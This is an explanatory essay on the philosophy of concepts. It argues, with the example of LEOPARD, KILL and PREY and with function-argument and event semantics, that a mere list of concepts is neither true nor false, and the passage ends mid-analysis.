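# Whether concepts alone amount to thought

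## Concepts, propositions and assertions

In philosophy and cognitive science, concepts are the parts from which thinkers build thoughts. A person who has the concept of a leopard can think about leopards when none is in view, and can use the same concept to believe that leopards climb trees, to want to see one, or to wonder whether the shape in the grass is one. Writers put the names of concepts in capitals, so LEOPARD is the concept, "leopard" is the English word, and a leopard is the animal. If a mind has LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, does it thereby represent anything about how the world is, or does it still lack the claim that leopards kill their prey? Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, traces a version of this puzzle to Plato's *Sophist*. The puzzle also arises today, because psychologists credit some animals with concepts and computer scientists look for concepts inside language models.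 Answering it requires several distinctions that everyday talk of "ideas" and "thoughts" blurs.

### What a concept is

Most research on concepts deals with lexical concepts, which correspond to single words. BIRD is a lexical concept, unlike BIRDS THAT EAT REDDISH WORMS IN THE EARLY MORNING HOURS, an example from Laurence and Margolis (1999), *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. Laurence and Margolis do not restrict the word "concept" to lexical concepts, however. They point out that BLACK CAT consists of BLACK and CAT, and that most of the reasons for calling BLACK and CAT concepts apply equally to the compound. But they consider a mental representation on the scale of a complete thought, one that may express a whole proposition, "too big" to be a concept, so they define concepts as "sub-propositional mental representations".

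This is a decision about how to use a word, and they defend it only by saying that it seems wrong to apply "concept" to representations regardless of size. But length doesn't determine whether a representation is a concept. LEOPARD THAT KILLED A GOAT LAST NIGHT is long and still a concept, because it only describes a kind of animal, while *that a leopard killed a goat last night* is hardly longer and is a proposition.

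Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, sort the answers into three families.

The prevailing view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental symbols, something like words in a mental language. On this view, thinking takes place in an internal system of representation, and beliefs are structured items in that system. For example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these two beliefs together cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. Each belief is made up of concepts, such as DAVE, CATHY and TALLER, and what it represents depends on what those concepts stand for and how they are arranged. Supporters like the view because it explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited stock of concepts. Daniel Dennett, a critic, observed that most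 people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though hardly anyone has ever had a mental sentence to that effect.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, identify concepts with abilities. Having the concept LEOPARD, for example, might mean being able to tell leopards from other animals and draw certain inferences about them. They do so largely because they distrust inner symbols. A person can explain the words of a second language by translating them into the first, but Dummett saw no sense in explaining the first language by translating it into an earlier mental language, since the mental words would need explaining too. Defenders of symbols reply that abilities also need explaining, and that the best explanation is likely to involve representations.

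The remaining family of views takes concepts to be abstract objects, usually what the German logician Gottlob Frege called senses. A sense is a way of thinking about something, which different people can share. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to one man through different senses, so someone who knows that Orwell was Orwell can still learn that Orwell was Blair. Christopher Peacocke turned this into a test, on which two concepts are distinct if and only if swapping one for the other somewhere in a complete content can change whether that content is potentially informative. LEOPARD and PANTHERA PARDUS are different concepts by this test, even though they pick out the same cats. The usual objection is that abstract objects have no causes or effects, so saying that a mind "grasps" them is a metaphor that needs explaining.

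These positions are more compatible than they look. Laurence and Margolis suggest that Frege could have accepted both mental symbols and senses, with senses as the symbols' meanings. On any of these views, LEOPARD is smaller than the claim that leopards kill their prey. It is a symbol within a larger symbol, one of several abilities that a thinker exercises in judging, or a constituent of an abstract content.

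People also use "concept" for everything that somebody knows or assumes about a subject, which can prejudge whether concepts alone amount to thought. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, keeps the word for the representation itself and calls the information that goes with it a *conception*. A conception can include prototypes, remembered examples and plain facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A zoologist's conception of leopards surely includes the fact that they kill their prey. If that fact counts as part of the concept LEOPARD, the concept contains a complete claim by definition, so having the concept is enough for having the claim.

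### Propositions and truth

The sentence "Polaris is a star", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, expresses a proposition, while its predicate, "is a star", expresses a concept. A proposition is a content that is true or false. Crawford introduces the notion with two speakers, one of whom says "Snow is white" and the other "La neige est blanche". In a clear sense, they have said the same thing and, if they are sincere, believe the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition.

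Philosophers also use "proposition" for the meaning of a sentence, and the word's different uses don't always pick out the same thing. If two people each say "I'm hungry", Crawford notes, their sentences have the same meaning in one sense but express different propositions, one about each speaker. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), suspected that the ordinary conception of a proposition was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". For the question about LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, it matters mainly that propositions are true or false.

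A proposition's truth value is whether it is true or false, and its truth conditions are how the world must be for it to be true. Pollock (2004), in *The Structure of Thought*, makes this exact using a method from philosophical logic. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and a truth condition is a function from possible worlds to truth values. For the proposition that leopards kill their prey, the function gives the value *true* for each world in which they do and *false* for a world in which they swallow it alive. The actual truth value is the value for the actual world. Someone who understands the proposition but has never found out whether leopards kill their prey therefore knows its truth condition but not its truth value.

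A proposition's truth condition does not capture everything about it. "A sister is a female sibling" and "a brother is a male sibling" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same truth condition, but they seem to most philosophers to express different propositions. Still, every proposition has a truth condition, and philosophers call content that has a truth condition "truth-evaluable".

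Concepts also have a relation to truth, but English makes it easy to confuse being *true of* something with being true. LEOPARD is true of each leopard and false of each zebra. KILL applies to things in ordered pairs, so it is true of a leopard and an impala, in that order, if the leopard kills the impala. UNICORN is true of nothing, but that does not make it false, just as the abundance of leopards does not make LEOPARD true. Asking whether LEOPARD is true makes sense only if we specify what it might be true of. If we point to an animal, the question has an answer, but we are then asking about the complete claim that this animal is a leopard. A proposition can be true or false without such an addition. Some philosophers use this difference to argue that a list of concepts is neither true nor false.

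Saying that a concept "picks out" or "applies to" things can cause a related confusion. Shea distinguishes a semantic sense of "picks out" from a psychological one. In the semantic sense, LEOPARD picks out leopards because it refers to them, regardless of what anyone is doing. In the psychological sense, a person picks something out by categorising it, and can do so wrongly. If a tourist takes a cheetah for a leopard, the mistake is in the judgement *that is a leopard*, which combines LEOPARD with the tourist's way of singling out the animal. So when an animal or a child sorts things correctly or incorrectly, it is worth asking whether what is correct or incorrect is a concept or a small but complete thought about the thing in front of them.

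### Two meanings of "thought"

"Thought" can mean either what someone thinks or the act of thinking it. If two rangers think that leopards kill their prey, there is one thought in the first sense and two in the second.

Philosophers have used the word "thought" in both senses. Frege's "thoughts", as Margolis and Laurence note, are propositions and so are not psychological states. Pollock's are mental objects that come into existence when someone entertains them, stay in working memory for a while and then cease to exist. In Frege's sense the two rangers share a thought, while in Pollock's each has his own. Frege did, however, describe judging, or acknowledging something as true, as an inner mental process in a 1914 draft letter quoted by Van der Schaar (2018) in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*. He added that whether a thing is true does not depend on the person who knows it.

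The question of whether concepts alone amount to thought can be read in two ways. It can be about whether LEOPARD, KILL and PREY together make up a content that is true or false, or about whether a mind in which the three are active is thinking. A simple test in English separates the two. When LEOPARD merely comes to mind, a person is thinking *of* leopards, and this is ordinarily called thinking. The person need not be thinking *that* anything is so, and only what follows the "that" can be true or false.

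### From having concepts to making claims

A girl who has learned from books to tell leopards from lions may also understand what killing is and know that some animals are the prey of others, without ever having connected leopards with killing. An accurate list of her concepts would include LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, but it would not show whether she had ever put them together.

When the girl wonders whether leopards kill their prey or live on what lions leave behind, she now represents a proposition. It has a truth value, which she does not know, and she has not committed herself to the proposition. Pollock mentions that people can also fear, hope or desire that something is true, or just contemplate it in the spirit of "What if ...?" Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition. Belief, doubt and intention are propositional attitudes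 too. A single proposition can be the object of any number of attitudes, so the girl's brother may dread what she is only curious about.

Later a guide tells the girl that leopards kill their prey, and she believes him. The guide has made an assertion, which is the act of putting a proposition forward as true. Her belief is a state in which she takes the same proposition to be true. People often assert what they believe, but a liar asserts what he does not believe, and most people never assert most of their beliefs. Both assertion and belief go beyond wondering, since when the girl was only wondering, she neither took the proposition to be true nor put it forward as true.

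The girl first combined her concepts into something with a truth condition, which let her wonder about leopards. When she went from wondering to believing, her attitude changed but the proposition did not. An account of combination has to explain, among other things, why *leopards kill their prey* and *their prey kill leopards* differ although both contain LEOPARD, KILL and PREY. Belief can't explain the difference, because one can wonder about or believe either. Conversely, even a perfect account of how the concepts fit together would leave open whether the girl believed the result. Combining concepts produces something true or false that a person can assert, but a person can combine them without asserting the result.

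Shea observes that concepts combine into thoughts that can be true or false, and also into larger concepts, such as his example PET FISH. Similarly, LEOPARD and PREY can form LEOPARD PREY, a concept that applies to impalas and many other animals that leopards hunt. A mind that had formed this concept would have combined two concepts but would not yet have anything true or false. Only combinations that make a complete claim matter here.

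All this applies as readily to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as it does to people. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The many layers of a neural network transform these numbers one after another. From the last layer's output, the program computes how probable each possible next token is, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. An investigator who finds activity for LEOPARD, KILL and PREY in the middle layers can ask whether the network has also combined these concepts, and in which order. It is a separate question whether a model that prints "Leopards kill their prey" has asserted anything.

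## The argument that a list of concepts is neither true nor false

The girl in the example had LEOPARD, KILL and PREY before she had ever connected leopards with killing. At that stage the three concepts did not amount to a claim that could be true or false. The reasoning behind this verdict is short:

1. A thought is truth-evaluable.
2. A lexical concept by itself is not truth-evaluable.
3. Collecting lexical concepts does not make them truth-evaluable.
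4. So a concept inventory is not yet a thought.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is partly a decision about how to use the word "thought", which also has wider uses. Premise 2 depends on the difference between being true and being true of something, as LEOPARD is true of each leopard. Premise 3 needs the most support, because collections often have properties that their members lack. Enough trees together are a forest, for example, though no single tree is. Someone who grants that LEOPARD, KILL and PREY are each neither true nor false still needs a reason to think the same of the three together.

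### Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Frege

In Plato's *Sophist* (translated 1921), a character called the Stranger divides words into verbs, which indicate actions, and nouns, which indicate whoever performs them. He says that a speaker who recites only verbs, such as "walks, runs, sleeps", states nothing, even if they list every verb there is. The same goes for a list of nouns, such as "lion, stag, horse". His example of the shortest possible statement is "a man learns", which joins a noun to a verb. But each of his lists contains only one kind of word, so one could reply that they fail to state anything only because the other kind is missing. LEOPARD, KILL and PREY include both noun-like and verb-like concepts, and Plato's examples don't show whether a mixed list would be enough.

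In *Categories*, Aristotle listed words of different kinds, "man", "white", "runs" and "wins", as examples of expressions that are neither true nor false. He held that statements arise only when someone combines such terms. In *On Interpretation*, he extended the point from speech to thought, where truth and falsity also require "combination and separation". He mentioned the word "goat-stag", which means something but is neither true nor false until a speaker adds "is" or "is not". The example is a good one because readers might call the word itself false on the ground that there are no goat-stags. He also observed that the phrase "a footed animal with two feet" does not owe its unity to its words following one another without a break, and he left the question of what does unify it to another inquiry.

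Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, tied concepts more closely to claims. He wrote that the understanding can use concepts only to judge by means of them, and he called them "predicates of possible judgments". The concept of body, for instance, is a concept because it can apply to other representations, such as that of metal in the judgment "every metal is a body". For Kant, then, LEOPARD is essentially something to judge with. But his definition refers only to possible judgments, and a person can have LEOPARD without having made any particular judgment about leopards.

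In his *Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege stated the context principle, that one should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence. Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, compares Frege's four wordings of it. Two of them, read literally, imply that a word has no meaning outside a sentence. This would be far too strong for the argument about lists, which needs each item on a list to have its own content. Cariani rejects the literal reading anyway, because any theory of names can give the meaning of "Michelle Obama" outside a sentence.

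On a much weaker reading of the principle, a word's meaning is whatever it contributes to the meanings of sentences, much as a football striker's objectives contribute to the team's. In Dummett's version, which concerns understanding, a person can grasp the parts of thoughts only as potential parts of complete thoughts. Cariani takes the principle to be about explanation, meaning that nobody can fully explain what a word means without referring to the meanings of sentences.

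Any of these milder readings is enough for premise 2, because on all of them LEOPARD can have a content that contributes to claims without being a claim. A person can also accept the argument without treating sentences as more basic than words. Reichard, in *Grammar, Ontology and the Unity of Meaning*, rejects the idea that word meanings are abstracted from more basic sentence meanings, but still holds that a collection of the meanings of a sentence's parts cannot be true or false.

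### How many claims fit one list

The best reason to accept premise 3 is that one list fits many claims, and these claims can differ in truth value. Even without words such as "every" and "some", there are two ways to assign the roles of killer and victim, and one can affirm or deny the result. This gives four claims:

- Leopards kill their prey.
- Leopards do not kill their prey.
- Their prey kill leopards.
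- Their prey do not kill leopards.

Kant's table classifies judgements by quality (whether they affirm or deny) and by quantity (whether they concern all, some or one of a kind). Quantity makes the number of possible claims grow quickly. Suppose PREY applies to prey animals such as impalas. Adding "some" or "every" to both LEOPARD and PREY gives four combinations. In each, either phrase can have the wider scope, which means that the other phrase depends on it. If K(l, p) stands for "leopard l kills prey animal p", then ∀l∃p K(l, p) means that every leopard kills some prey animal or other, whereas ∃p∀l K(l, p) means that there is a single prey animal that every leopard kills. That makes eight readings, but scope makes no difference when both words are the same, so six remain.

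No two of the six readings are equivalent, as the table shows. It gives the truth value of each reading after three different hunts in an imaginary reserve with two leopards, A and B, and two prey animals, 1 and 2. When the leopards kill an animal together, each counts as having killed it.

| Reading | A kills 1, B kills 2 | A kills both | A and B together kill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some leopard kills some prey animal | true | true | true |
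| Every leopard kills every prey animal | false | false | false |
| Every leopard kills some prey animal or other | true | false | true |
| There is one prey animal that every leopard kills | false | false | true |
| There is one leopard that kills every prey animal | false | true | false |
| For every prey animal, some leopard or other kills it | true | true | false |

No two rows are the same. Exchanging killer and victim produces six more claims, such as that some prey animal kills some leopard. None of these is equivalent to any of the originals, because if the leopards killed every prey animal and no prey animal killed a leopard, all the originals would be true and all the reversed claims false. Putting "it is not the case that" in front of each of the twelve doubles the number again. On a day when nothing kills anything, the twelve affirmative claims are all false and the twelve denials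 all true, so no denial is equivalent to an affirmation. There are therefore 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 non-equivalent claims. The calculation assumes several animals of each kind because, with only one leopard, claims about "some leopard" and "every leopard" would be equivalent.

Twenty-four is a minimum, because it leaves out "Leopards kill their prey". That sentence doesn't mean that every leopard kills, since it can be true even if some cub has never killed anything, but it means more than that some leopard kills something. Hinzen (2014), in *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?*, similarly points out that "Birds fly", "Birds often fly" and "Most birds fly" express three different propositions.

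Suppose several leopards go hunting and each kills one animal. The list LEOPARD, KILL, PREY would be true if it meant that every leopard kills some prey animal, and false if it meant that one leopard kills all the prey animals. The concepts are the same in both cases, so something else must settle the truth value.

Adding SOME, EVERY and NOT to the list would still leave it compatible with many claims, even if each of the six items had to occur exactly once. "Not" can go in front of any of the four readings that mix "some" with "every", under either assignment of roles, which gives eight claims. Putting "not" between the two phrases gives four more, for example "some leopard does not kill every prey animal", so there are at least twelve non-equivalent claims. Adding KILLER and VICTIM would not help either, because the list would still leave open which of the two goes with LEOPARD. Philosophers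 call the general difficulty of explaining how a proposition is more than a list of its parts the problem of the unity of the proposition. Aristotle had already remarked that "every" does not turn its subject into a universal but makes the proposition universal. In other words, "every" affects how the whole claim works, which a separate entry on a list cannot do.

People who see LEOPARD, KILL and PREY side by side usually take them to mean that leopards kill their prey. One reason is that a written list has an order, and English readers treat what comes before a verb as its subject. Another is that they already know that leopards kill their prey and not the reverse. Background knowledge doesn't settle how to read HYENA, KILL and LION, since hyenas and lions sometimes kill each other. Guessing from background knowledge is also biased towards true claims, so someone who guesses this way would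 misunderstand a child who believed that impalas hunt leopards.

A more detailed inventory could record how strongly the concepts are associated. Psychologists have modelled memory as a network in which each concept is a node, and activity spreads from one node to its neighbours along links of varying strength. Hinzen argues that such a network has no subjects, predicates or truth values, because DOG and BARK can be strongly linked without either being the subject. He contrasts "A collie is a dog", which is true, with "A dog is a collie", which uses the same concepts. Some of these models seem to store facts, but they use labels such as HAS WINGS and CAN FLY, in which "has" and "can" already express the relation between a subject and a predicate. So a network that represents that birds have wings contains more than associations.

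Pietroski, in *Concepts, Meanings and Truth*, thinks that even putting words together grammatically is not enough to produce something true or false. On his view, linguistic meanings are instructions for building concepts that lie between those of single words and truth-evaluable judgements, and reaching a judgement takes further cognitive work. If he is right, the argument about lists still stands, but a list is further from a claim than the comparison with sentences suggests.

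### Single words, weather and images

A person who shouts "Fire!" has told others something, and may be wrong, although "fire" expresses only one lexical concept. A ranger who looks at fresh tracks and says "Leopard" has identified the animal that made them. The philosopher Robert Stainton has argued that speakers make genuine assertions with words and phrases that are not abbreviated sentences, but Aristotle denied that anyone makes a statement with a noun or a verb alone, even in answer to a question.

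Stainton seems to have the stronger argument, but his cases don't show that LEOPARD alone can be true or false. When the ranger says "leopard" while looking at the tracks, he applies the concept to whatever made them. If he reads "leopard" aloud from the index of a field guide, he uses the same word and concept but cannot be mistaken about any animal. Hinzen similarly says that when a one-year-old points and says "dog", the word and the gesture together refer to a particular dog. A claim needs something besides the concept, whether the situation or unspoken grammar supplies it.

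"It is raining" poses a slightly different problem, since "it" doesn't refer to anything. P. F. Strawson called such sentences feature-placing, because they place a feature, such as rain or snow, without picking out an individual that has it. They are a good reason to doubt Plato's requirement that every sentence have a subject, at least if a subject must be a thing that the sentence is about. Yet the feature has to be placed somewhere. If one person in Nairobi and another in Windhoek say "It is raining" at the same moment, they use the same lexical concept, but one may be right and the other wrong. RAIN is therefore true or false only together with a time and a place. A complete thought may thus contain only one lexical concept, so counting concepts is a poor way to tell whether someone is thinking a complete thought.

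Recognising a leopard takes a judgement about the animal, as well as the concept LEOPARD and good eyesight. When recognition is mistaken, as with the tourist and the cheetah, the mistake is in that judgement. Someone can have the concept without judging anything, as a tourist who is fast asleep does. This holds even if concepts are abilities, as Dummett and Kenny thought, because having the ability to make such judgements is different from making one.

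Other critics would reject premise 1. A man who pictures a leopard, or keeps his attention on a rustling bush, is thinking in an ordinary sense of the word, even if there is nothing for him to be right about. Aristotle himself wrote of thoughts that involve neither truth nor falsity, and said that a verb on its own fixes the hearer's attention without expressing a judgement. Hinzen does not dispute that people can think in images or feelings. Pollock, however, uses "thought" only for mental objects that have, or purport to have, truth values. When he thinks that an apple is red, he does not count the part of that thought that represents the apple as a thought.

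Arguing over the word "thought" gains little, because anyone who prefers the wider use can drop premise 1 and conclude only that a list of concepts is neither true nor false, which is what matters for LEOPARD, KILL and PREY. Mental images don't threaten this weaker conclusion, because an image is more than a list. A picture of a leopard with its jaws around an impala's throat differs from a picture of an impala goring a leopard, although the same animals appear in both. Philosophers can disagree about whether an accurate picture is true without supposing that its parts could be accurate if they weren't arranged.

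### Whether anyone can have concepts without beliefs

All these replies assume that it makes sense to separate LEOPARD from what a person believes about leopards. Cummins (2002), in *Truth and Meaning*, argues that it does not. He imagines asking someone what "elevator" means. The person describes a little room that moves up and down a shaft in a building, mentions pulleys and buttons, and draws a diagram. Anyone would accept that this person has the concept, because the answer shows some basic knowledge of elevators. Cummins concludes that a concept is a body of knowledge, or a theory, which we identify by its topic, as we do with a book.

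His other main example is about milking a cow. Suppose a farmhand has a mental symbol that refers to cows but is otherwise arbitrary, like a word. The symbol won't help him find the cow in the barn, since it contains no information about how cows look, and once he has found her it won't help him find the udder. He needs stored knowledge at each step, and the symbol is useful only as a cue for retrieving it.

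Inferentialists reach a similar position from the philosophy of language. They hold that having a concept means having mastered certain inferences, so a person who called something a leopard but saw no reason to conclude that it was an animal would not have LEOPARD. Robert Brandom is a well-known inferentialist, and Cariani counts him among those who have openly embraced the context principle. Because an inference leads from one claim to another, this view, like Cummins's, implies that nobody can have LEOPARD without being able to use complete claims about leopards. If having the concept also requires believing some of those claims, then the argument would be about a mind that could not exist, one that had only concepts.

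A defender of the argument could answer with Shea's distinction between a concept and a conception, and assign everything the farmhand knows about cows to his conception. But Cummins would reply that a symbol without that knowledge is not what psychologists mean by a concept, so the defender needs a reason for leaving the knowledge out of the concept.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was an atomist, who held that lexical concepts have no internal structure and hence do not contain beliefs. Salo (2002), in *Lexical Atomism and the Principle of (Psycho)semantic Compositionality*, sets out the case for this view, starting from how people learn language. A child who can already use "love", "Mary" and "John" and now learns "James" gains five new sentences at once, from "James loves Mary" to "James loves James". By Salo's estimate, a very young child already commands more than 10²⁰ expressions, far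 too many to have learned separately. The obvious explanation is that the meanings of complex expressions depend systematically on the meanings of their parts.

This causes trouble for theories on which a concept includes information about typical examples. A typical pet might be a dog, which looks nothing like a typical fish, yet a typical pet fish is a goldfish in a bowl. No rule lets us work out the typical pet fish from the typical pet and the typical fish, because it depends on which fish people happen to keep. People nevertheless understand PET FISH as soon as they have PET and FISH. Atomists infer that facts about typical pets are not part of PET and, by the same reasoning, that beliefs about typical leopards are not part of LEOPARD.

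Cummins notes that no logical procedure will combine a theory of stripes with a theory of fish to produce a theory of striped fish. Since he is sure that concepts are theories, he gives up the assumption that they combine in the way truth-conditional semantics requires. The atomist starts from almost the same observation but, being sure that concepts combine, denies that they are theories.

Neither argument is decisive. The pet fish example counts against putting statistical information into concepts, but Salo admits that definitions would combine easily, since a pet fish is something that is a pet and a fish. He objects to definitions because words like "fish" don't seem to have any. An inferentialist who ties LEOPARD to a few strict inferences, such as the one from being a leopard to being an animal, therefore avoids the pet fish problem, but has to explain why those inferences belong to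 the concept and others don't. Atomists can agree that the farmhand in the cow example relies on stored knowledge, and Cummins acknowledges that many of them do. His example shows that a bare symbol has little practical use, but not that the knowledge is part of the symbol's meaning.

If atomism is correct, the argument about lists holds in its original form. A mind could in principle have the concepts LEOPARD, KILL and PREY without having formed any claim with them, even if any actual animal or person would need some knowledge of leopards to use LEOPARD.

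If Cummins or the inferentialists are correct, no mind could have concepts without also having claims, but most of the argument survives. The beliefs that come with LEOPARD, such as that leopards are animals, are already complete claims, and an inferentialist who explains concepts by their place in claims is not suggesting that adding concepts together produces a claim. These beliefs will also usually leave the 24 claims open. The girl may know that leopards are large spotted cats and have no opinion about what they kill. Even suppose that nobody could have LEOPARD without believing that leopards kill their prey. We could then infer that the girl believes this, but she could still wonder whether any prey animal has ever killed a leopard, and her list of concepts would be the same before and after she wondered. Knowing which concepts someone has therefore still does not tell us which claims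 she has formed with them.

We can still infer something from the list about which claims she could form. Salo notes that several philosophers, among them Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke, treat systematicity as a condition on thought. They hold that a creature that can't think that impalas kill leopards can't really think that leopards kill impalas either. On this view, an inventory of LEOPARD, KILL and PREY is evidence that she can form a range of claims, but not that she has formed any particular one.

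Cummins raises a harder problem for any account of how such claims come about. Suppose a listener hears "The man holding the brown shoe is my brother" and builds a mental sentence with the right truth condition, in which each symbol activates a body of knowledge about men, shoes or the colour brown. In his view, the listener is still far from having a conception of the situation the speaker described, because bodies of knowledge do not simply merge when the symbols are combined.

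## How concepts combine into a content with truth conditions

Cummins's listener may have had only a thin conception of the man with the brown shoe, but the mental sentence the listener built had the right truth condition. The claim that a leopard killed the prey, which is about a single event, shows how separate concepts can lead to such a sentence. Linguists and logicians have two standard ways of building this claim from LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, and both need more than those three concepts.

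### Functions and arguments

A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Following Frege, many semanticists treat the meaning of a verb as a function whose outputs are truth values. Glanzberg's *Lexical Meaning, Concepts, and the Metasemantics of Predicates* illustrates this with "Ann smokes". "Ann" stands for Ann, and "smokes" stands for the function λx. x smokes, where λx marks x as the place for the input. The function gives *true* for anyone who smokes and *false* for anyone who doesn't, so applying it to Ann gives the truth value of the sentence.

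KILL needs two inputs, and semanticists usually let it take them one at a time:

KILL = λy.λx. x killed y

The function KILL takes the victim first and gives another function, which takes the killer and gives a truth value. Suppose that in the imaginary reserve with leopards A and B and prey animals 1 and 2, the only killing has been of animal 1 by leopard A. KILL(1) is then the function λx. x killed 1, which gives *true* for A and *false* for B and both prey animals. So KILL(1)(A) is true. Reversing the inputs gives KILL(A)(1), which is false because animal 1 did not kill leopard A.

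Frege described a concept with an empty place as unsaturated, and linguists still call filling the place "saturation". Pietroski points out in *Semantic Monadicity with Conceptual Polyadicity* that a mind might lack the ability to fill one place at a time. A creature's concept of killing might apply only to complete pairs of killer and victim. The creature could then represent that A killed animal 1, but it would have no concept that applies to whatever killed animal 1.

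The sentence we want contains "the prey" and "a leopard" where the example had 1 and A. THE takes the concept PREY and gives the one prey animal that is relevant in the context. If the rangers are discussing animal 1, THE(PREY) is animal 1. If both prey animals are equally relevant, THE has no output, and the rangers do not yet have a definite claim. "A leopard" is harder, because it doesn't stand for any particular leopard that could go into the function. LEOPARD is itself a function from things to truth values, so we need something that takes two such functions:

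SOME = λP.λQ. there is at least one x for which P(x) and Q(x) are both true

Combining the concepts gives SOME(LEOPARD)(KILL(THE(PREY))). This is true if at least one leopard killed the prey, and in the reserve leopard A did. With EVERY instead of SOME, the result would be false, since leopard B killed nothing. SOME and EVERY determine how many leopards must have killed the prey for the claim to be true.

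Glanzberg remarks that an entry such as λx. x smokes is perfect for combining but explains little about what "smokes" means. The entry for KILL has the same fault, because it uses the word "killed" to specify which pairs the function maps to true.

### Events and roles

If a leopard killed the prey at night by the river, then it killed the prey at night, and it killed the prey. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, traces a tradition in semantics to inferences like these, starting with the inference from "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" to "Jones buttered the toast". KILL as defined above has no place for the night or the river. We could give it extra places, but it would then be a different function in each sentence, and nothing in the definitions would explain why one sentence follows from another.

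Davidson (2001), in an essay first published in 1967, proposed that such sentences are about events. An event in this sense happens once, at a particular time. "At night" and "by the river" describe the event, and leaving out part of a description never makes a true description false. Later semanticists also separated the participants from the verb and gave each of them a role, a development that Maienborn (2011), in *Event semantics*, calls the neo-Davidsonian turn. On this approach, "A leopard killed the prey" becomes:

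∃e∃x [LEOPARD(x) ∧ KILL(e) ∧ AGENT(e, x) ∧ PATIENT(e, the prey) ∧ PAST(e)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and the brackets show which part of the formula each ∃ applies to. The variable e stands for an event and x for an individual. LEOPARD(x) means that x is a leopard, and KILL(e) means that e is a killing. AGENT(e, x) means that x does e, and PATIENT(e, the prey) means that e happens to the prey. PAST(e) means that e happened before the time of speaking. The whole formula means that there was a killing whose agent was a leopard and whose patient was the prey.

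Exchanging the roles gives a different claim:

∃e∃x [LEOPARD(x) ∧ KILL(e) ∧ AGENT(e, the prey) ∧ PATIENT(e, x) ∧ PAST(e)]

The second formula means that the prey killed a leopard, which is false in the reserve. Both formulas contain the same concepts, including AGENT and PATIENT, but the variables link them differently. The x that is a leopard is the agent in the first formula and the patient in the second. A brain or a neural network has no written variables, so it would need another way to make this link.

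Variables also keep descriptions of different events apart. Pietroski discusses an example, credited to Gareth Evans, in which Brutus pokes Caesar softly with a red stick while poking him sharply with a blue one. It does not follow that Brutus poked Caesar softly with a blue stick. The event analysis predicts this because there are two pokes, and the soft one is with the red stick.

We can also build the claim about the leopard one step at a time. In the table, the dots stand for everything in the row above.

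| Expression | What the step adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KILL(e) | the kind of event | a concept true of every killing |
| ... ∧ PATIENT(e, the prey) | a role and definite reference | a concept true of killings of that animal |
| ... ∧ ∃x[LEOPARD(x) ∧ AGENT(e, x)] | the other role and quantity | a concept true of killings of that animal by a leopard |
| ... ∧ PAST(e) | time | a concept true of past killings of that animal by a leopard |
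| ∃e[...] | existence | a claim, true if there is such an event |

The first four expressions are true of some events and false of others, but none of them is true or false by itself. Each conjunction makes the concept more specific, and we could also add the river, the night and the colour of the leopard's eyes without reaching a claim. The final ∃e turns the concept into the claim that there is at least one event of the kind described.

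Polarity, the difference between affirming and denying, also depends on where the negation sign goes. If ¬ means "it is not the case that", putting it in front of the completed formula means that no leopard killed the prey. Putting it directly in front of KILL(e) means that a leopard did something to the prey other than killing it, which would be true if the leopard had first chased it. Williams (2020) treats the description of events as the core of a clause, and tense, negation, quantification and mood as separate matters. On this view, a statement and the corresponding question can share a core.

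### Typical pets and typical fish

Both derivations assume that LEOPARD is definitely true or false of each thing. Psychologists often describe concepts differently. On the prototype view, LEOPARD consists of weighted features, such as having spots and climbing trees, and people classify an animal by how similar it is to the prototype. On rival views, a concept is a set of remembered examples or a small theory. Glanzberg notes that none of these is the kind of thing that can take an argument and give a truth value.

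Prototypes also combine badly with one another. A goldfish, for example, is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded that concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts must combine. The psychologist James Hampton replies in his chapter of Hampton and Winter (2017), *Compositionality and Concepts in Linguistics and Psychology*, that people's concepts do not combine in the strictly logical way this argument requires.

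In one of his experiments, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". By the logic of ∧, they should have accepted only the activities they had put in both categories. But they also accepted 25% of the games they had not counted as sports and 54% of the sports they had not counted as games. Simple inconsistency doesn't explain this, because they rejected only 11% of the activities they had put in both categories.

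Hampton thinks that people combine two concepts by pooling their features. Suppose the concepts of a sport and a game each have three features, and an activity needs two of a concept's features to qualify. The combined concept has six features and requires four. An activity with all three features of a sport and one feature of a game then counts as a sport which is a game, although it doesn't count as a game. People also adjust the pooled features. They don't expect pet birds to be cuddly or to fly south in winter, but they expect them to live in cages and to talk, which they don't expect of pets or birds in general.

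These findings make it doubtful that ∧ describes how people ordinarily combine categories, but they give less reason to doubt the derivation of "A leopard killed the prey". Hampton expects the logical rule to fail mainly when the contents of two concepts overlap or interact, as those of SPORT and GAME do, and being a killing has little in common with being in the past. Pooling features also produces only a more complicated concept. However well an animal matched a prototype that combined leopards, killing and prey, we could not tell from the match whether it was the killer or the victim.

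Glanzberg's solution keeps the inner structure of concepts out of the combination altogether. Drawing on work in linguistics, he analyses "x kills y" as follows:

[[x ACT] CAUSE [BECOME [y ⟨DEAD⟩]]]

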